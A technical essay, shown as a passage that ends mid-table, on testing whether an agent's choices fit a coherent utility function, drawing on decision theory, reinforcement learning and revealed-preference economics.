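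Richard Ngo, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), doubts that any such judgement will make the test work. Like Omohundro, he considers a traveller who pays $50 for each leg of a loop through three cities. The traveller has wasted $150 if utility depends on the state of the world at each moment, but is satisfying a preference for travelling in circles if utility depends on the world's whole history. He notes that no theorem about coherent preferences settles whether utility should depend on states or histories.

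He also argues that ordinary goals are often about the whole history. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. The state of the world in any one year doesn't show whether this has happened, because the records could be lost or forged. Another person might want to play a great song from beginning to end, and wouldn't be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

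A commenter on Wentworth's post gives the similar case of Bob, who wants to get out of debt but also wants always to act with honour and integrity. Suppose we judge Bob's choices only by his final bank balance. In one situation he turns down a dishonest way to become richer, and in another he takes an honest one. If the same two balances were available both times, his choices are a reversal, and the test wrongly implies that he doesn't care which balance he ends with.

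Ngo's last objection is that nobody ever returns to exactly the same state. The traveller comes back to San Francisco older and with new memories. We ignore such details when we judge people, so if someone refuses an ice cream and accepts it a second later, we call that inconsistent. But the theory allows an agent to care a great deal about these details. Ngo concludes that the test works only relative to the features of the world that humans consider important, and he would rather give up formal coherence as a way of predicting real behaviour. In a note added later, he says that he is no longer confident that his two definitions are useful, though he still stands by the essay's overall argument.

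We don't need to record whole histories for the book and the song, though. For the book, one extra bit is enough to record whether a year has yet gone by without a reader. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh likewise recommend adding information from the past to the state when a goal doesn't fit the original states. One bit at most doubles the number of final states, so routes still merge and the test can still rule out some behaviour. In the row of rooms, adding a bit gives at most eight final states however long the run, while ten steps allow 57,314 different routes.

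Adding a single bit to the final state can change the verdict. Suppose the state also records whether the agent has ever been in D. Q, which failed under every restriction on rewards for rooms, now passes. With a horizon of two or more, its choices require almost all final states to have equal value, but ending in C without ever having been in D can be worth less. Q never ends that way if it has a move left, because it leaves C for D. Yet nothing in its behaviour suggests that a visit to D matters to it, since it makes the same move from C whether or not it has been in D. Under Broome's rule, we would need some reason why a visit to D could matter before we let utility depend on it.

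Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, gives a rule for how much history a state should record. Two histories count as the same state if they end in the same place and the agent would rank all ways of continuing in the same order after either. The resulting states record only the differences that matter to the agent, but there can be infinitely many of them even when the original problem has finitely many. The rule takes the agent's preferences as given, so an observer who is still trying to find out whether the agent has consistent preferences can't apply it directly.

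### What it takes for rewards to add up

Others have asked what an agent's preferences must be like before a particular form of utility can represent them. They begin with four axioms that von Neumann and Morgenstern introduced for choices between lotteries. An agent that satisfies these axioms maximises the average of some utility function. When the outcomes are whole runs, the axioms allow that function to give every run its own number, unrelated to the others, and the best move may then depend on everything the agent has done so far. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show how each of three further axioms narrows this down:

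| Additional axiom | What it requires | Utility of a run |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing more | Any number for each run |
| Memorylessness | The past doesn't affect how the agent ranks possible futures | A reward for each move, and a multiplier on everything after it |
| Additivity | Changing what came before doesn't affect the ranking, even when it changes in only one branch of a lottery | The sum of the rewards for each move |
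| Path-obliviousness | Only the start and the end matter | A number for the end minus a number for the start |

Final-state utility belongs in the last row. Runs that start in the same room have the same number for the start, so the agent ranks them by where they end. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess, tennis and freestyle swimming as activities in which only the result counts, and contrast them with gymnastics, figure skating and diving.

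Memorylessness alone does not guarantee that rewards add up. Suppose each half of run A is better than the corresponding half of run B. If rewards add up, A must be better overall. Under memorylessness alone, A might be worse, because the moves in the first half can also change how much the second half counts.

Pitis derives a similar formula from seven axioms, one of which requires plans made before a move to agree with preferences after it. The value of an action is an immediate reward plus a discount factor times the value of what follows. The discount factor can depend on the state and the action, and it can be greater than 1 in some cases, as long as the distant future eventually counts for less.

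In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) replace the additional axioms with a single one. In its simplest form, the axiom applies when an agent has an equal chance of two futures and one extra step must be added to the start of one of them. The agent must be indifferent to which future the step delays, even if it greatly prefers one. The general form lets each step have its own discount factor between 0 and 1. Given the four basic axioms, the general form holds if and only if a reward that depends only on the latest step, together with those discount factors, represents the agent's preferences. Without it, one can still define a step's reward as the change in utility it brings, but that reward may depend on the whole history.

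They illustrate a violation with an agent that has two possible actions in each of two states. Its designer wants it to take different actions in the two states and doesn't mind which action goes with which state. No reward that depends only on the latest step makes exactly those two policies optimal. If both were optimal, a policy that copied one in the first state and the other in the second would also be optimal, and it would take the same action in both states. Adding the agent's earlier actions to the state solves the problem.

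Each of the designer's two policies, considered alone, is optimal for some reward. The violation appears only when we compare several policies, as in Pitis's example against a fixed discount factor. An agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths and can jump down to a lower path but never climb back. Staying on the low path is worth 100, on the high path 50 and on the middle path 0, and Pitis also assigns values to routes that include jumps. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards that match the values of the low path and the routes with jumps would make the high path worth −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. No fixed discount factor avoids this reversal.

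Yet Pitis also proves that, for any fixed discount factor, some reward makes the agent's best policy optimal and gives every state the right value under that policy. The errors affect only the values of policies that the agent doesn't follow, so an observer who knows only the agent's policy cannot tell that a fixed discount factor misrepresents the agent's preferences.

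## When outcomes are uncertain

So far the agent has always known which room it is in and where each move leads. Suppose instead that the doors in the row of rooms jam one time in ten, leaving the agent where it was. A policy then determines only the probability that the agent ends in each room. Economists call this list of probabilities a *lottery*.

An agent that maximises *expected utility* ranks lotteries by the average value of their final states, weighted by probability. The sizes of the values now matter as well as their order. A sure 1 is better than an even chance of 0 or 1.5, but worse than an even chance of 0 or 3. Adding the same number to every value, or multiplying them all by a positive number, still leaves the ranking unchanged.

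### One inequality for each choice

We can compare one step at a time, as before. For each state and time, take the lottery over final states that the agent gets by following its policy. For each move it passes up, take the lottery it would get by making that move and then returning to its policy. Subtracting the second lottery from the first, state by state, gives a *difference vector* d. The agent's choice is optimal for v exactly when

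d · v ≥ 0,

where d · v multiplies each entry of d by the value of its final state and adds up the results. Since the probabilities in both lotteries add up to 1, the entries of d add up to 0, so constant utility satisfies every such inequality. If nothing is left to chance, d has a single +1 and a single −1, and the inequality is an arrow in the preference graph.

Jamming doors change the verdict on policy P, under which the agent swaps A and B, goes from C to D and stays in D. With one step left, every comparison gives an old arrow multiplied by 0.9, so v(D) ≥ v(A) = v(B) ≥ v(C) as before. The change comes with two steps left, when an agent in B sets out for A and could have set out for C:

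| | Ends in A | Ends in B | Ends in C | Ends in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to enter A, then follows P | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |
| Tries to enter C, then follows P | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Difference | 0.09 | 0.81 | −0.09 | −0.81 |

Since A and B have equal value, the inequality reduces to

v(B) ≥ 0.9 v(D) + 0.1 v(C).

With reliable doors, the same choice required v(B) ≥ v(D), so A, B and D had to be worth the same. Now D can be slightly better, because an agent that leaves B for D might get stuck in C. If C is worth 0 and D is worth 1, A and B can be worth anything from 0.9 to 1, the same range that a discount factor of 0.9 gave earlier. With a horizon of three, the agent gets a second try at the door from C to D, so the range narrows to 0.99 to 1.

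Checking one deviation at a time is still enough. For any other plan the agent could follow from some state, the policy's lottery minus the plan's lottery is a weighted sum of one-step difference vectors. Each vector corresponds to one deviation at a particular state and time, and its weight is the probability that the plan reaches that state at that time and then makes that deviation. So if v satisfies all the one-step inequalities, it also satisfies the inequality for the whole plan.

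### Testing with a linear programme

The inequalities are linear in the unknown values, so we can search for a utility that fits by solving a *linear programme*, which maximises a weighted sum of the unknowns subject to linear constraints. We require d · v ≥ 0 for every difference vector d, keep all values in v between −1 and 1, and maximise the sum of all the d · v.

If the maximum is positive, the solution is a non-constant utility for which the policy is optimal. If the maximum is zero, every utility for which the policy is optimal makes all the agent's options equally good in every state. When all the rooms are connected, only constant utilities do that, so the policy is not optimal for any non-constant utility.

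A second programme looks for a utility that makes every choice strict. We discard any difference vector that is zero, since it compares two ways of getting the same lottery. We also drop the limits on v and require d · v ≥ 1 for every remaining d. The number 1 is arbitrary, because if every d · v is positive, we can scale v up until each is at least 1. With chance involved, giving every final state a different value is no longer enough to make choices strict. For example, if three final states have values 0, 1 and 2, a sure 1 ties with an even chance of 0 or 2.

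Economists run similar programmes on purchases. Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017), in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*, study buyers who divide their money among payments that each depend on an uncertain event. Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, explains how they handle expected utility with known probabilities. A budget allows infinitely many portfolios of these payments, but it is enough to compare each purchase with the affordable portfolios in which every payment is either zero or an amount the buyer chose somewhere in the data. With K purchases and n possible events, this requires at most (nK)² inequalities.

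### When the differences cancel

We can also describe the policies that fail without solving for v. The description replaces the linked groups of the preference graph, and we can derive it from the difference vectors. A *non-negative combination* of these vectors multiplies each by a weight of zero or more and adds up the results. Then:

*Only constant utility fits if and only if the non-negative combinations of the difference vectors include every vector whose entries add up to zero.*

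If they include every such vector, then for any two final states x and y they include the vector with +1 for x and −1 for y, so any v that fits has v(x) ≥ v(y). They also include its opposite, so v(y) ≥ v(x). Any v that fits therefore gives all final states the same value.

For the converse, suppose some vector w whose entries add up to zero is not one of the combinations. The combinations form a convex cone, so by a standard separation theorem, a flat surface through the origin separates them from w. This means some v has d · v ≥ 0 for every difference vector d, but w · v < 0. The policy is optimal for v because of the first inequality, and v is not constant because a constant v would make w · v equal to zero.

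With n final states, the vectors whose entries add up to zero form a space of n − 1 dimensions, and it takes at least n vectors to fill this space with non-negative combinations. This is the counterpart of the earlier result that a failing graph needs at least n arrows.

The condition for strict choices is simpler:

*Some utility makes every choice strict if and only if no non-negative combination, with at least one positive weight, cancels to zero.*

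If some weighted average of the difference vectors d is zero, then the same weighted average of the numbers d · v is zero for any v, so those numbers cannot all be positive. Conversely, if no weighted average is zero, the weighted averages form a convex set that does not contain zero, so by separation again there is some v for which d · v is positive for every d.

If we scale the weights so that they add up to 1, we can treat them as probabilities. Suppose we draw one of the agent's choice problems at random with these probabilities and give the agent what it chose there. This is one large lottery over final states, and giving the agent what it rejected would be another. When the differences cancel, the two lotteries are identical, so the agent can't have been better off with its choice every time.

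The cookie trader shows how this works when outcomes are certain. It chose carrot over cookie, pizza over carrot, and cookie over pizza. If we pick one of these three trades at random, each with probability 1/3, the mixtures of chosen and rejected items are the same: both give each item with probability 1/3.

If final states are sums of money and more is better, a mixture can rule out a policy even when the agent is free to break ties. Suppose the rejected mixture is at least as likely as the chosen one to exceed any given amount, and more likely for at least one amount. Then any increasing utility function ranks the rejected mixture higher, so at least one of the original choices was a mistake.

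Results of this kind go back at least to the 1970s. In *What were you thinking?*, Gilboa and Samuelson (2022) credit Fishburn's *Separation theorems and expected utilities* (1975) with highlighting how useful separation theorems are for testing expected utility, and say their own arguments rely on such theorems. Their criterion looks for a combination of options that is dominated in every state of the world, and they describe the one Border derived in 1992 as the closest to it in spirit. Cancellation is weaker evidence than domination, because two equal mixtures contradict only strict preferences.

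### A sure 3,000 or a chance of 4,000

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979) studied a pair of choices in which cancellation occurs without any cycle. In the first, a person takes 3,000 for sure instead of an 80% chance of 4,000. In the second, the same person takes a 20% chance of 4,000 instead of a 25% chance of 3,000. Each gamble otherwise pays nothing.

| | 0 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
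| First choice: chosen minus rejected | −0.2 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Second choice: chosen minus rejected | 0.05 | −0.25 | 0.2 |

The second difference is exactly minus a quarter of the first. The two inequalities therefore point in opposite directions, and both hold only if

v(3,000) = 0.8 v(4,000) + 0.2 v(0).

If the person faces the first choice with probability 1/5 and the second with probability 4/5, both mixtures give a 16% chance of 4,000, a 20% chance of 3,000 and a 64% chance of nothing.

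The earlier equalities were between the utilities of two final states, but this one is between the utility of a sure outcome and the expected utility of a lottery. It doesn't force utility to be constant, since utilities of 0 for nothing, 0.8 for 3,000 and 1 for 4,000 fit both choices and increase with the amount of money. With three outcomes, the difference vectors would have to fill a plane to force constant utility, and these two fill only a line. To fail the weaker test, the person would have to make further odd choices, such as taking 4,000 over 3,000 on one occasion and nothing over 3,000 on another.

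The two choices can also belong to one policy. Suppose an agent can take a trip that leads to a room with probability 25% and otherwise leaves it with nothing. In the room, it would take the sure 3,000 over the 80% chance of 4,000. Before setting out, it can exchange the trip for a 20% chance of 4,000, and it does. It would have had the same 20% chance if it had set out and planned to take the 80% chance in the room, but its policy is to turn that option down there.

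These choices can violate the *independence* axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, a person who prefers one lottery to another must still prefer it after we mix both with the same third lottery in the same proportion. The second pair of options is the first pair mixed with a 75% chance of nothing. The choices therefore violate independence if both preferences are strict, but not if the equality above holds, because the person is then only breaking ties.

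A few recorded choices can't show whether people who choose this way are breaking ties, but violations of independence are common enough that economists have built theories around them. Fishburn (1996), in *Expected utility*, cites an example from Kahneman and Tversky's study in which a majority of 94 respondents violated the axiom. Quah (2025) reports a later experiment that tested all the axioms of expected utility together for each subject. For the vast majority of subjects, departures from independence were small compared with departures from more basic requirements, such as having a consistent ranking or preferring lotteries that are better across the board. So a person's choices may fail the linear programme for reasons unrelated to risk.

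An agent may also have a goal that conflicts with independence. In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) give the example of an agent that finds any risk of a certain disaster unacceptable. The agent ranks every plan that might lead to the disaster below every plan that can't, and compares plans that might lead to it only by the probability of disaster. They prove that an agent can have an optimal policy even when, as in this example, no reward function expresses its preferences.

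Our test would give the wrong result for this agent. Suppose it strictly prefers a cookie to a carrot and takes the cookie when there is no danger. In another room there is a 10% chance of disaster whatever it does, so it doesn't care which food it gets, and it takes the carrot. The difference vectors are "cookie minus carrot" and 0.9 times "carrot minus cookie". They cancel after rescaling, which implies that the two foods are worth the same only if the agent averages utilities.

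### Agents that cannot see where they are

In *A simple toy coherence theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell regard moves with random outcomes as a narrow kind of uncertainty that is easy to add to their result. But they write that an agent's uncertainty about its current state "completely destroys the proof", because it no longer makes sense to assign values to earlier states.

To see why, suppose the doors are reliable again but rooms B and C are dark and look the same. The agent has one move remaining and can go left, go right or stay. Ending in A is worth 3, ending in D is worth 2, and ending in B or C is worth nothing. An agent that could see would go left from B and right from C. In the dark, the agent has to make the same move in both rooms. If it is equally likely to be in either room, going left is worth 1.5 on average, going right 1 and staying 0, so it should go left.

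If it happens to be in C, it ends in B although D was within reach. The preference graph would record this as B over D, and any utility that fits would have to value B at least as highly as D, which is false of this agent. The value V(C) = 2 from Bellman's recursion doesn't help, since the agent can secure that 2 only by giving up the 3 it would get from B. The correct inequality averages over the rooms it might be in. Going left instead of right requires only that

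½v(A) + ½v(B) ≥ ½v(C) + ½v(D).

An observer who knows the probability the agent assigns to each room can put such inequalities in the linear programme, with the agent's history in place of the state. Colaço Carr and colleagues define a policy as a rule that gives a move (or a probability for each move) after every sequence of actions and observations. They call a policy optimal if no other policy leads to a better lottery over whole runs from any history that can occur. Checking one deviation at a time works for an agent that remembers its history. But if the agent must make the same move whenever it sees the same thing, changing its move after one history also changes it after every other history that ends in the same observation, so this check is no longer enough.

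Hidden states also give agents a reason to make moves that look wasteful. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door, and the agent can open only one. It can look through a window first, but looking shrinks the prize by a tenth. If the full prize is worth 1 and nine-tenths of it is worth 0.9, guessing has an expected value of 0.5 and looking first has a value of 0.9. The agent looks, finds the prize on the left and ends with nine-tenths of it. An observer who knew all along where the prize was would say that the agent could have had the full prize. If the agent takes the full prize on another occasion, after being told where it is, the observer sees a reversal between the full prize and nine-tenths of it.

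Wentworth and Lorell also mention that the agent may use the state to store information for later. The agent in their theorem has no other memory, so it can remember that it has searched a room only by leaving some trace there, such as an open door. They suggest that deriving an agent that updates its beliefs properly would probably require separate memory, so that its choices could depend on all earlier states.

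### When the observer doesn't know the agent's beliefs

Ideally, one would infer the agent's probabilities together with its values. Inferring both is harder, because a difference in beliefs can look like a reversal of preference.

Suppose an agent chooses twice between two boxes, one holding a cookie and the other a carrot. The labels on the boxes are correct in the first trial, but someone has swapped them by mistake in the second. The agent opens the box labelled "cookie" both times, so it gets the cookie and then the carrot. If we record only what it got and what it could have had, it seems to reverse its preference, and we conclude that it values the two foods equally. But if the agent is 90% sure of the labels, and values the cookie at 1 and the carrot at 0, both choices are strictly optimal, because each time its expected utility is 0.9 from the box it opens and 0.1 from the other.

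An agent that prefers carrots and is 90% sure that the labels are wrong would do exactly the same. If q is the probability the agent gives to finding the cookie in the box it opens, its choice requires

(2q − 1)(v(cookie) − v(carrot)) ≥ 0.

If we know either v or q, this is linear in the other. If we know neither, it contains products of unknowns, which an ordinary linear programme can't handle.

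The test regains some of its power if we assume the agent's beliefs stay fixed. Suppose there are no labels and the agent learns nothing between the trials, but it opens the left box in one and the right box in the other. Its beliefs are the same both times, so the product above must be zero, which means the agent either values the two foods equally or thinks the cookie is equally likely to be in either box.

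Gilboa and Samuelson study the case where the observer knows the utilities but not the beliefs. In their example, an investment fund manager has to justify a series of valuations to a sceptic. Each option pays a known utility in each state of the world, and the manager has stated the sure amount that the option is worth. A single assignment of probabilities to the states explains all the valuations if and only if no combination of options, with positive or negative weights, pays less in every state than the same combination of the manager's valuations.

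In Gilboa and Samuelson's example, global warming has two possible long-run effects. One investment pays 1 under the first effect and nothing under the second, another pays the reverse, and a third pays 0.4 under both. No probabilities justify choosing the third, because one of the other two always has an expected payoff of at least 0.5. The manager might reply that nobody can put a precise probability on these effects. If she considers every probability from 0.4 to 0.6 and values each investment by its lowest expected payoff over that range, all three are worth 0.4 and she can defend her choice. Gilboa and Samuelson also give a test for this kind of reasoning, in which the sceptic may use at most one negative weight. This restriction makes the manager harder to refute.

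One could also ask the agent for its probabilities. Andrews proposes using a theorem of Bruno de Finetti to check the probabilities that a language model states. These fit some probability distribution if and only if nobody can combine bets at the stated odds to make a certain profit. A linear programme finds the largest such profit per unit staked. If a model gives both rain and no rain a probability of 60%, someone who bets half a unit against each gains 0.1 whatever the weather. Stated beliefs that pass this test may still differ from those that guide the model's choices, just as stated preferences may.

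### Testing beliefs and utility together

When both beliefs and utility are unknown, economists can still test purchases, because prices provide additional information. Echenique and Saito (2015) proved the main result, which Echenique's survey explains. A buyer divides an income among payments that depend on the state of the world, such as money if it rains and money if it stays dry. Their axiom applies to any list of pairs of payments in which the first payment of each pair is larger than the second, and each state and each purchase appears as often among the first payments as among the second. If we divide the price of the first payment in each pair by the price of the second, the product of these ratios must be at most 1.

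Purchases satisfy this axiom if and only if they maximise expected utility for some increasing, concave utility of money and some beliefs that give every state a positive probability. Concavity means that the buyer dislikes risk.

The matching counts are there to remove the unknowns. If the utility u is smooth and every payment is positive, then at the best affordable portfolio

p_t(s) = μ(s) u′(x_t(s)) / λ_t,

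where p_t(s) is the price of money in state s at purchase t, x_t(s) is the amount bought, μ(s) is the buyer's probability for the state, and λ_t is the value of one more unit of income. In the product of price ratios, every μ(s) appears as often above the line as below it, and so does every λ_t, so they cancel. Only ratios of marginal utilities u′ remain, with the larger payment on top each time. Since a concave u has a lower marginal utility at larger amounts, the product can't exceed 1.

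The following purchases fail the test although they contain no cycle:

| Purchase | Price of rain money | Price of dry money | Rain money bought | Dry money bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The first purchase cost 10, and the second would have cost 7 at the same prices, so the buyer revealed a preference for the first. At the second prices, the first bundle would have cost 6, more than the 5 the buyer spent. GARP therefore holds, and some increasing utility function fits. But the buyer bought more rain money in the first purchase (4 against 2) and more dry money in the second (3 against 2). The price ratios for these two pairs are 2/1 and 1/1, and their product is 2. A strong belief in rain could explain buying a lot of rain money, but not buying more of it when it was relatively more expensive and less dry money when that was relatively cheaper.

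Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, tested people's market choices against these theories. Most subjects chose consistently with maximising some utility function, which is a weaker requirement than having one set of beliefs and one utility of money (see the table). Failing the stronger test does not rule out maximising expected utility. Echenique points out that someone who maximises it but enjoys risk can fail a test that assumes risk aversion.

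The four rooms have no prices, and no natural scale on which one room is more of the same thing than another. How demanding a test of the agent's choices can be therefore depends largely on how freely its beliefs may vary between choices. Gilboa and Samuelson describe a related result from a textbook by Chambers and Echenique. If the probabilities can depend on the option the agent is evaluating, choices fit expected utility as long as they satisfy a single, quite weak condition. For a demanding test, the observer needs some independent knowledge of what the agent has seen and how its beliefs respond.

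### Goals and errors

Even when the agent knows everything, the inequality d · v ≥ 0 assumes that it chooses what is best for it. Armstrong and Mindermann argued in 2018 that behaviour alone can't separate an agent's goals from its errors. Suppose a policy for the rooms always heads for A and stays there. It fits an agent that values A most and chooses well. It also fits an agent that values A least and always picks its worst option, since reversing both the values and the rule of choice leaves every move the same. And it fits an agent that turns left out of habit, whatever it values. All three would act the same in every state at every time, so neither knowing the complete policy nor restarting the agent elsewhere can tell them apart.

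Assuming that an agent makes only occasional errors isn't enough to identify its goal. With one step left, an agent that follows policy Q makes a mistake in only one room if it wants to end in A or B, and also in only one room if it wants to end in C or D. The two explanations are symmetric, so neither is simpler, but they attribute opposite goals to the agent.

Philosophers have raised related doubts about people. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue against the common view that theorems deriving probabilities and utilities from preferences explain what degrees of belief and utilities are. Such a theorem may show that an agent chooses as if it had certain beliefs and values, but the agent may not actually have them. The agent that picks its worst option, for example, chooses as if it valued that option most.

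An observer can infer more about an agent's goal by assuming something about how the agent makes mistakes. The result about agents watched in two environments depends on such an assumption, and so does Wang and colleagues' correction for position bias. Someone who thought the language models really cared about taking the first option would have inferred a different goal from the same choices.

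## Measuring how far a policy is from passing, and how much a pass means

So far the test gives only a pass or a fail. An agent that usually chooses well may fail because of a few slips, so we need to measure how serious a failure is. We also need to know how often an agent without any goal would pass, because an agent that moves at random may pass by luck.

### Agents that are nearly optimal

Suppose an agent always ends in a final state whose value is within ε of the best it could have reached. An arrow from x to y then shows only that v(x) ≥ v(y) − ε. A reversal gives this inequality in both directions, so the two values can differ by at most ε, as *A simple toy coherence theorem* notes.

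This slack adds up along chains of arrows. In a linked group of n states, the shortest chain from one state to another never visits a state twice, so it has at most n − 1 arrows. The value can rise by at most ε along each arrow, so any two values in the group differ by at most (n − 1)ε.

Policy Q, which swaps A with B and C with D, reaches this limit with one step left. Let

v(A) = 3ε, v(B) = 2ε, v(D) = ε and v(C) = 0.

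The agent loses ε when it leaves A for B, goes from C to D instead of B, or leaves D for C. It loses nothing in B. With two steps, Q's graph has arrows in both directions between every pair of rooms except A and D, so the spread can be at most 2ε. With three steps, it also has arrows in both directions between A and D, and the limit falls to ε.

In general, the largest possible spread is ε times the length of the longest chain we need, taking the shortest route between each pair of states. We can turn this into a score. Scale the utility so that the worst final state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, and find the smallest ε for which some such utility fits. A policy that passes the test scores 0. For a policy that fails, the score is 1 divided by the length of that longest chain:

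| Policy | Smallest ε |
|---|---|
| Swaps each item for the next in a ring of a hundred, one step | 1/99 |
| Q with one step | 1/3 |
| Cookie trader with one step | 1/2 |
| Q with two steps | 1/2 |
| Q with three or more steps | 1 |
| Stays put in a world where it can go anywhere | 1 |

A score of 1 means that, for every non-constant utility function, the agent somewhere takes the worst outcome when the best is available. The agent in the ring barely fails, because we can assign utilities to its items so that it loses 1/99 of the utility range in each of 99 swaps and gains the whole range in the remaining one.

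Wentworth and Lorell also mention agents that lose up to ε at each time step. Such an agent can lose kε over k steps, so an arrow that appears only with k steps left implies only that v(x) ≥ v(y) − kε. Longer horizons still add arrows, but those arrows constrain the values less.

### Measuring waste in money

Economists usually measure failures in money, because prices provide a scale that doesn't depend on the utility function. Afriat proposed the best-known measure, the *critical cost efficiency index*, in 1973. It shrinks every budget by a factor e and keeps a comparison only if the rejected bundle would still have been affordable:

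p_t · x_s ≤ e p_t · x_t.

The index is the largest e for which the remaining comparisons satisfy GARP (strictly, the upper limit of such values). It is 1 if the original purchases satisfy GARP.

The buyer who took (0, 2) and (2, 0) spent 4 each time, when the other bundle would have cost 2. Both comparisons count as long as 4e is greater than 2, so the index is 0.5. The purchases fit a utility function only if we allow the buyer to waste up to half of each budget.

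Andrews points out that the index can equal 1 even when GARP fails. Suppose a buyer with 2 to spend takes (1, 1) at prices (1, 1), when (2, 0) also cost 2. At prices (2, 1), the same buyer spends 4 on (2, 0), when (1, 1) cost 3. These purchases violate GARP, but if we shrink the first budget at all, (2, 0) is no longer affordable and the cycle disappears. Andrews proves that this problem has probability zero if the experimenter draws the prices at random and independently for each choice, and the buyer always spends the whole budget.

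The *money pump index*, which Echenique, Lee and Shum introduced in 2011, measures what a trader could extract from someone whose purchases form a cycle. For each purchase in the cycle, take the amount by which it cost more than the next bundle would have cost at the same prices. Add up these amounts and divide by total spending. For the buyer with an efficiency index of 0.5, this gives

((4 − 2) + (4 − 2)) / (4 + 4) = 0.5.

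In the example with the exact tie, the money pump index is (0 + 1) / (2 + 4), or about 0.17, so it detects the violation that the efficiency index misses. But Andrews notes that money pump indices can jump when purchases change slightly. If the bundle (2, 0) contained slightly more of the first good, it would be unaffordable at the first prices, and the index would drop from 0.17 to 0.

The efficiency index is also easier to compute than the money pump index. A computer can find it by binary search, checking GARP at each value of e it tries. The money pump index is simple to compute for one cycle, but a long record of purchases can contain so many cycles that averaging over all of them is impractical. Smeulders and colleagues (2013) proposed using only the most and least costly cycles, which are easier to find.

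Andrews adapts the efficiency index to the stricter test for a single set of beliefs and a single concave utility of money. A pair of payments counts only if the larger payment, multiplied by e, is still larger than the other. The earlier purchases of rain money and dry money satisfied GARP, so their ordinary efficiency index is 1. They failed the stricter test because of two pairs, 4 against 2 and 3 against 2. The second pair stops counting when e falls to 2/3, so the new index is 2/3.

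None of these measures applies to the four rooms unless moving between them has a price.

### Counting the choices to discard

Houtman and Maks suggested a measure in 1985 that doesn't need prices. They looked for the fewest observations that must be discarded for the rest to satisfy the test. For a policy, each observation is the choice it makes in one state at one time, with all the arrows that choice produces.

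With one step left, Q makes four choices, and each room is the destination of exactly one of them. If we discard the choice made in D, the agent never ends in C when it has an alternative, so a utility of 0 in C and 1 elsewhere fits. Discarding any other single choice works the same way. For a utility without ties, we have to discard two choices, because the reversal between A and B and the reversal between C and D involve different choices. Discarding the choices in A and D is enough, since it leaves only A over B, A over C, D over B and D over C.

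How far a policy is from passing therefore depends on the test. In a world of four states where the agent can go anywhere, the agent that always stays put needs one discard for a non-constant utility but three for a tie-free one. The agent in the ring of a hundred items needs only one discard for either.

For a non-constant utility, fast algorithms can compute the number. It is the fewest choices we can discard to break every chain from x to y, for whichever pair of final states x and y needs the fewest. For each pair, this is a minimum cut problem, like finding the fewest pipes to close to stop water flowing from one place to another.

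For a tie-free utility, the problem is much harder. Suppose an agent always stays put in a building with one-way doors. With one step left, its preference arrows match the doors, and discarding its choice in a room removes every arrow out of that room. The fewest choices we must discard is therefore the fewest rooms we would have to close to eliminate every circular route. Finding them is the feedback vertex set problem, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large cases quickly.

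### How easily a random policy passes

A low score on any of these measures is impressive only if aimless behaviour would usually score worse. With one step left in the four rooms, an agent has 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 possible policies. By checking the arrows of each, we find:

- 11 fit a utility without ties.
- 20 fit a non-constant utility, but only if some rooms have equal value.
- 5 fit only constant utility.

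By the earlier quick check, a policy can fail only if every room is the destination of some choice. With four choices and four rooms, each room must be the destination of exactly one choice. The only policies that meet this condition are the one that stays in every room, the three that swap one pair of neighbouring rooms and stay elsewhere, and Q, which swaps both pairs. These are the five failures, and each links the four rooms into one group.

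So an agent that picks its policy at random has a 31 in 36 chance of passing, or 86%. An agent that pursues a goal without mistakes always passes. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that the agent has a goal, rather than a random policy, by only 36/31, or about 1.2. Passing the tie-free test is better evidence, since it multiplies the odds that the agent has a tie-free goal, rather than a random policy, by 36/11, or about 3.3.

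Adding rooms to the row makes the two tests move in opposite directions:

| Rooms in the row | Policies | Fit a non-constant utility | Fit a tie-free utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12 | 75% | 42% |
| 4 | 36 | 86% | 31% |
| 10 | 26,244 | 99.7% | 5.4% |

In a row of ten rooms, a random policy almost always misses at least one room, so it almost always passes the weaker test. But it has more chances to produce a reversal, so it rarely passes the stricter test.

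More time makes the tie-free test harder, but in these rows it doesn't make the weaker test harder. A room that the last move never leads to can keep its value of 0 at every horizon, as C did under P, and a policy whose last move leads to every room has already failed the weaker test. If the agent of the four rooms has to use the same rule for two steps, only 4 of the 36 rules pass the tie-free test, and each of them takes the shortest route to one particular room and stays there.

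*The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (Bronars, 1987) makes the same kind of comparison for shoppers. It simulates buyers who choose at random from each budget and measures the share that violates GARP. This share is the *power* of the test. If it is low, the budgets offer few opportunities to fail, even for a buyer who chooses at random.

We can calculate the power for the two budgets above, with 4 to spend at prices (1, 2) and then at (2, 1). Suppose a buyer picks a point uniformly at random on each budget line. The purchases violate GARP only if the buyer spends at most a third of the budget on the cheaper good both times. This happens with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so a random buyer passes eight times out of nine. If only the budget changed and prices stayed the same, no buyer could violate GARP.

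### The odds that a policy came from a goal

Passing also means more if the policy is one that an agent with a goal would be likely to have. Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024), in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, turn this idea into a measure. They compare two ways of generating a policy. One picks a move at random in every state. The other picks a reward between −1 and 1 at random for each move, then picks one of the policies that are optimal for those rewards. The *coherence* of a policy π is the ratio

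P(π | sampling rewards) / P(π | sampling policies).

With one step left in the four rooms, we can use a simplified version in which we draw random values for the final rooms instead of rewards for moves. Ties then have probability zero, and all 24 rankings of the rooms are equally likely. If we instead sample policies directly, each has probability 1/36.

| Policy | Rankings it fits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
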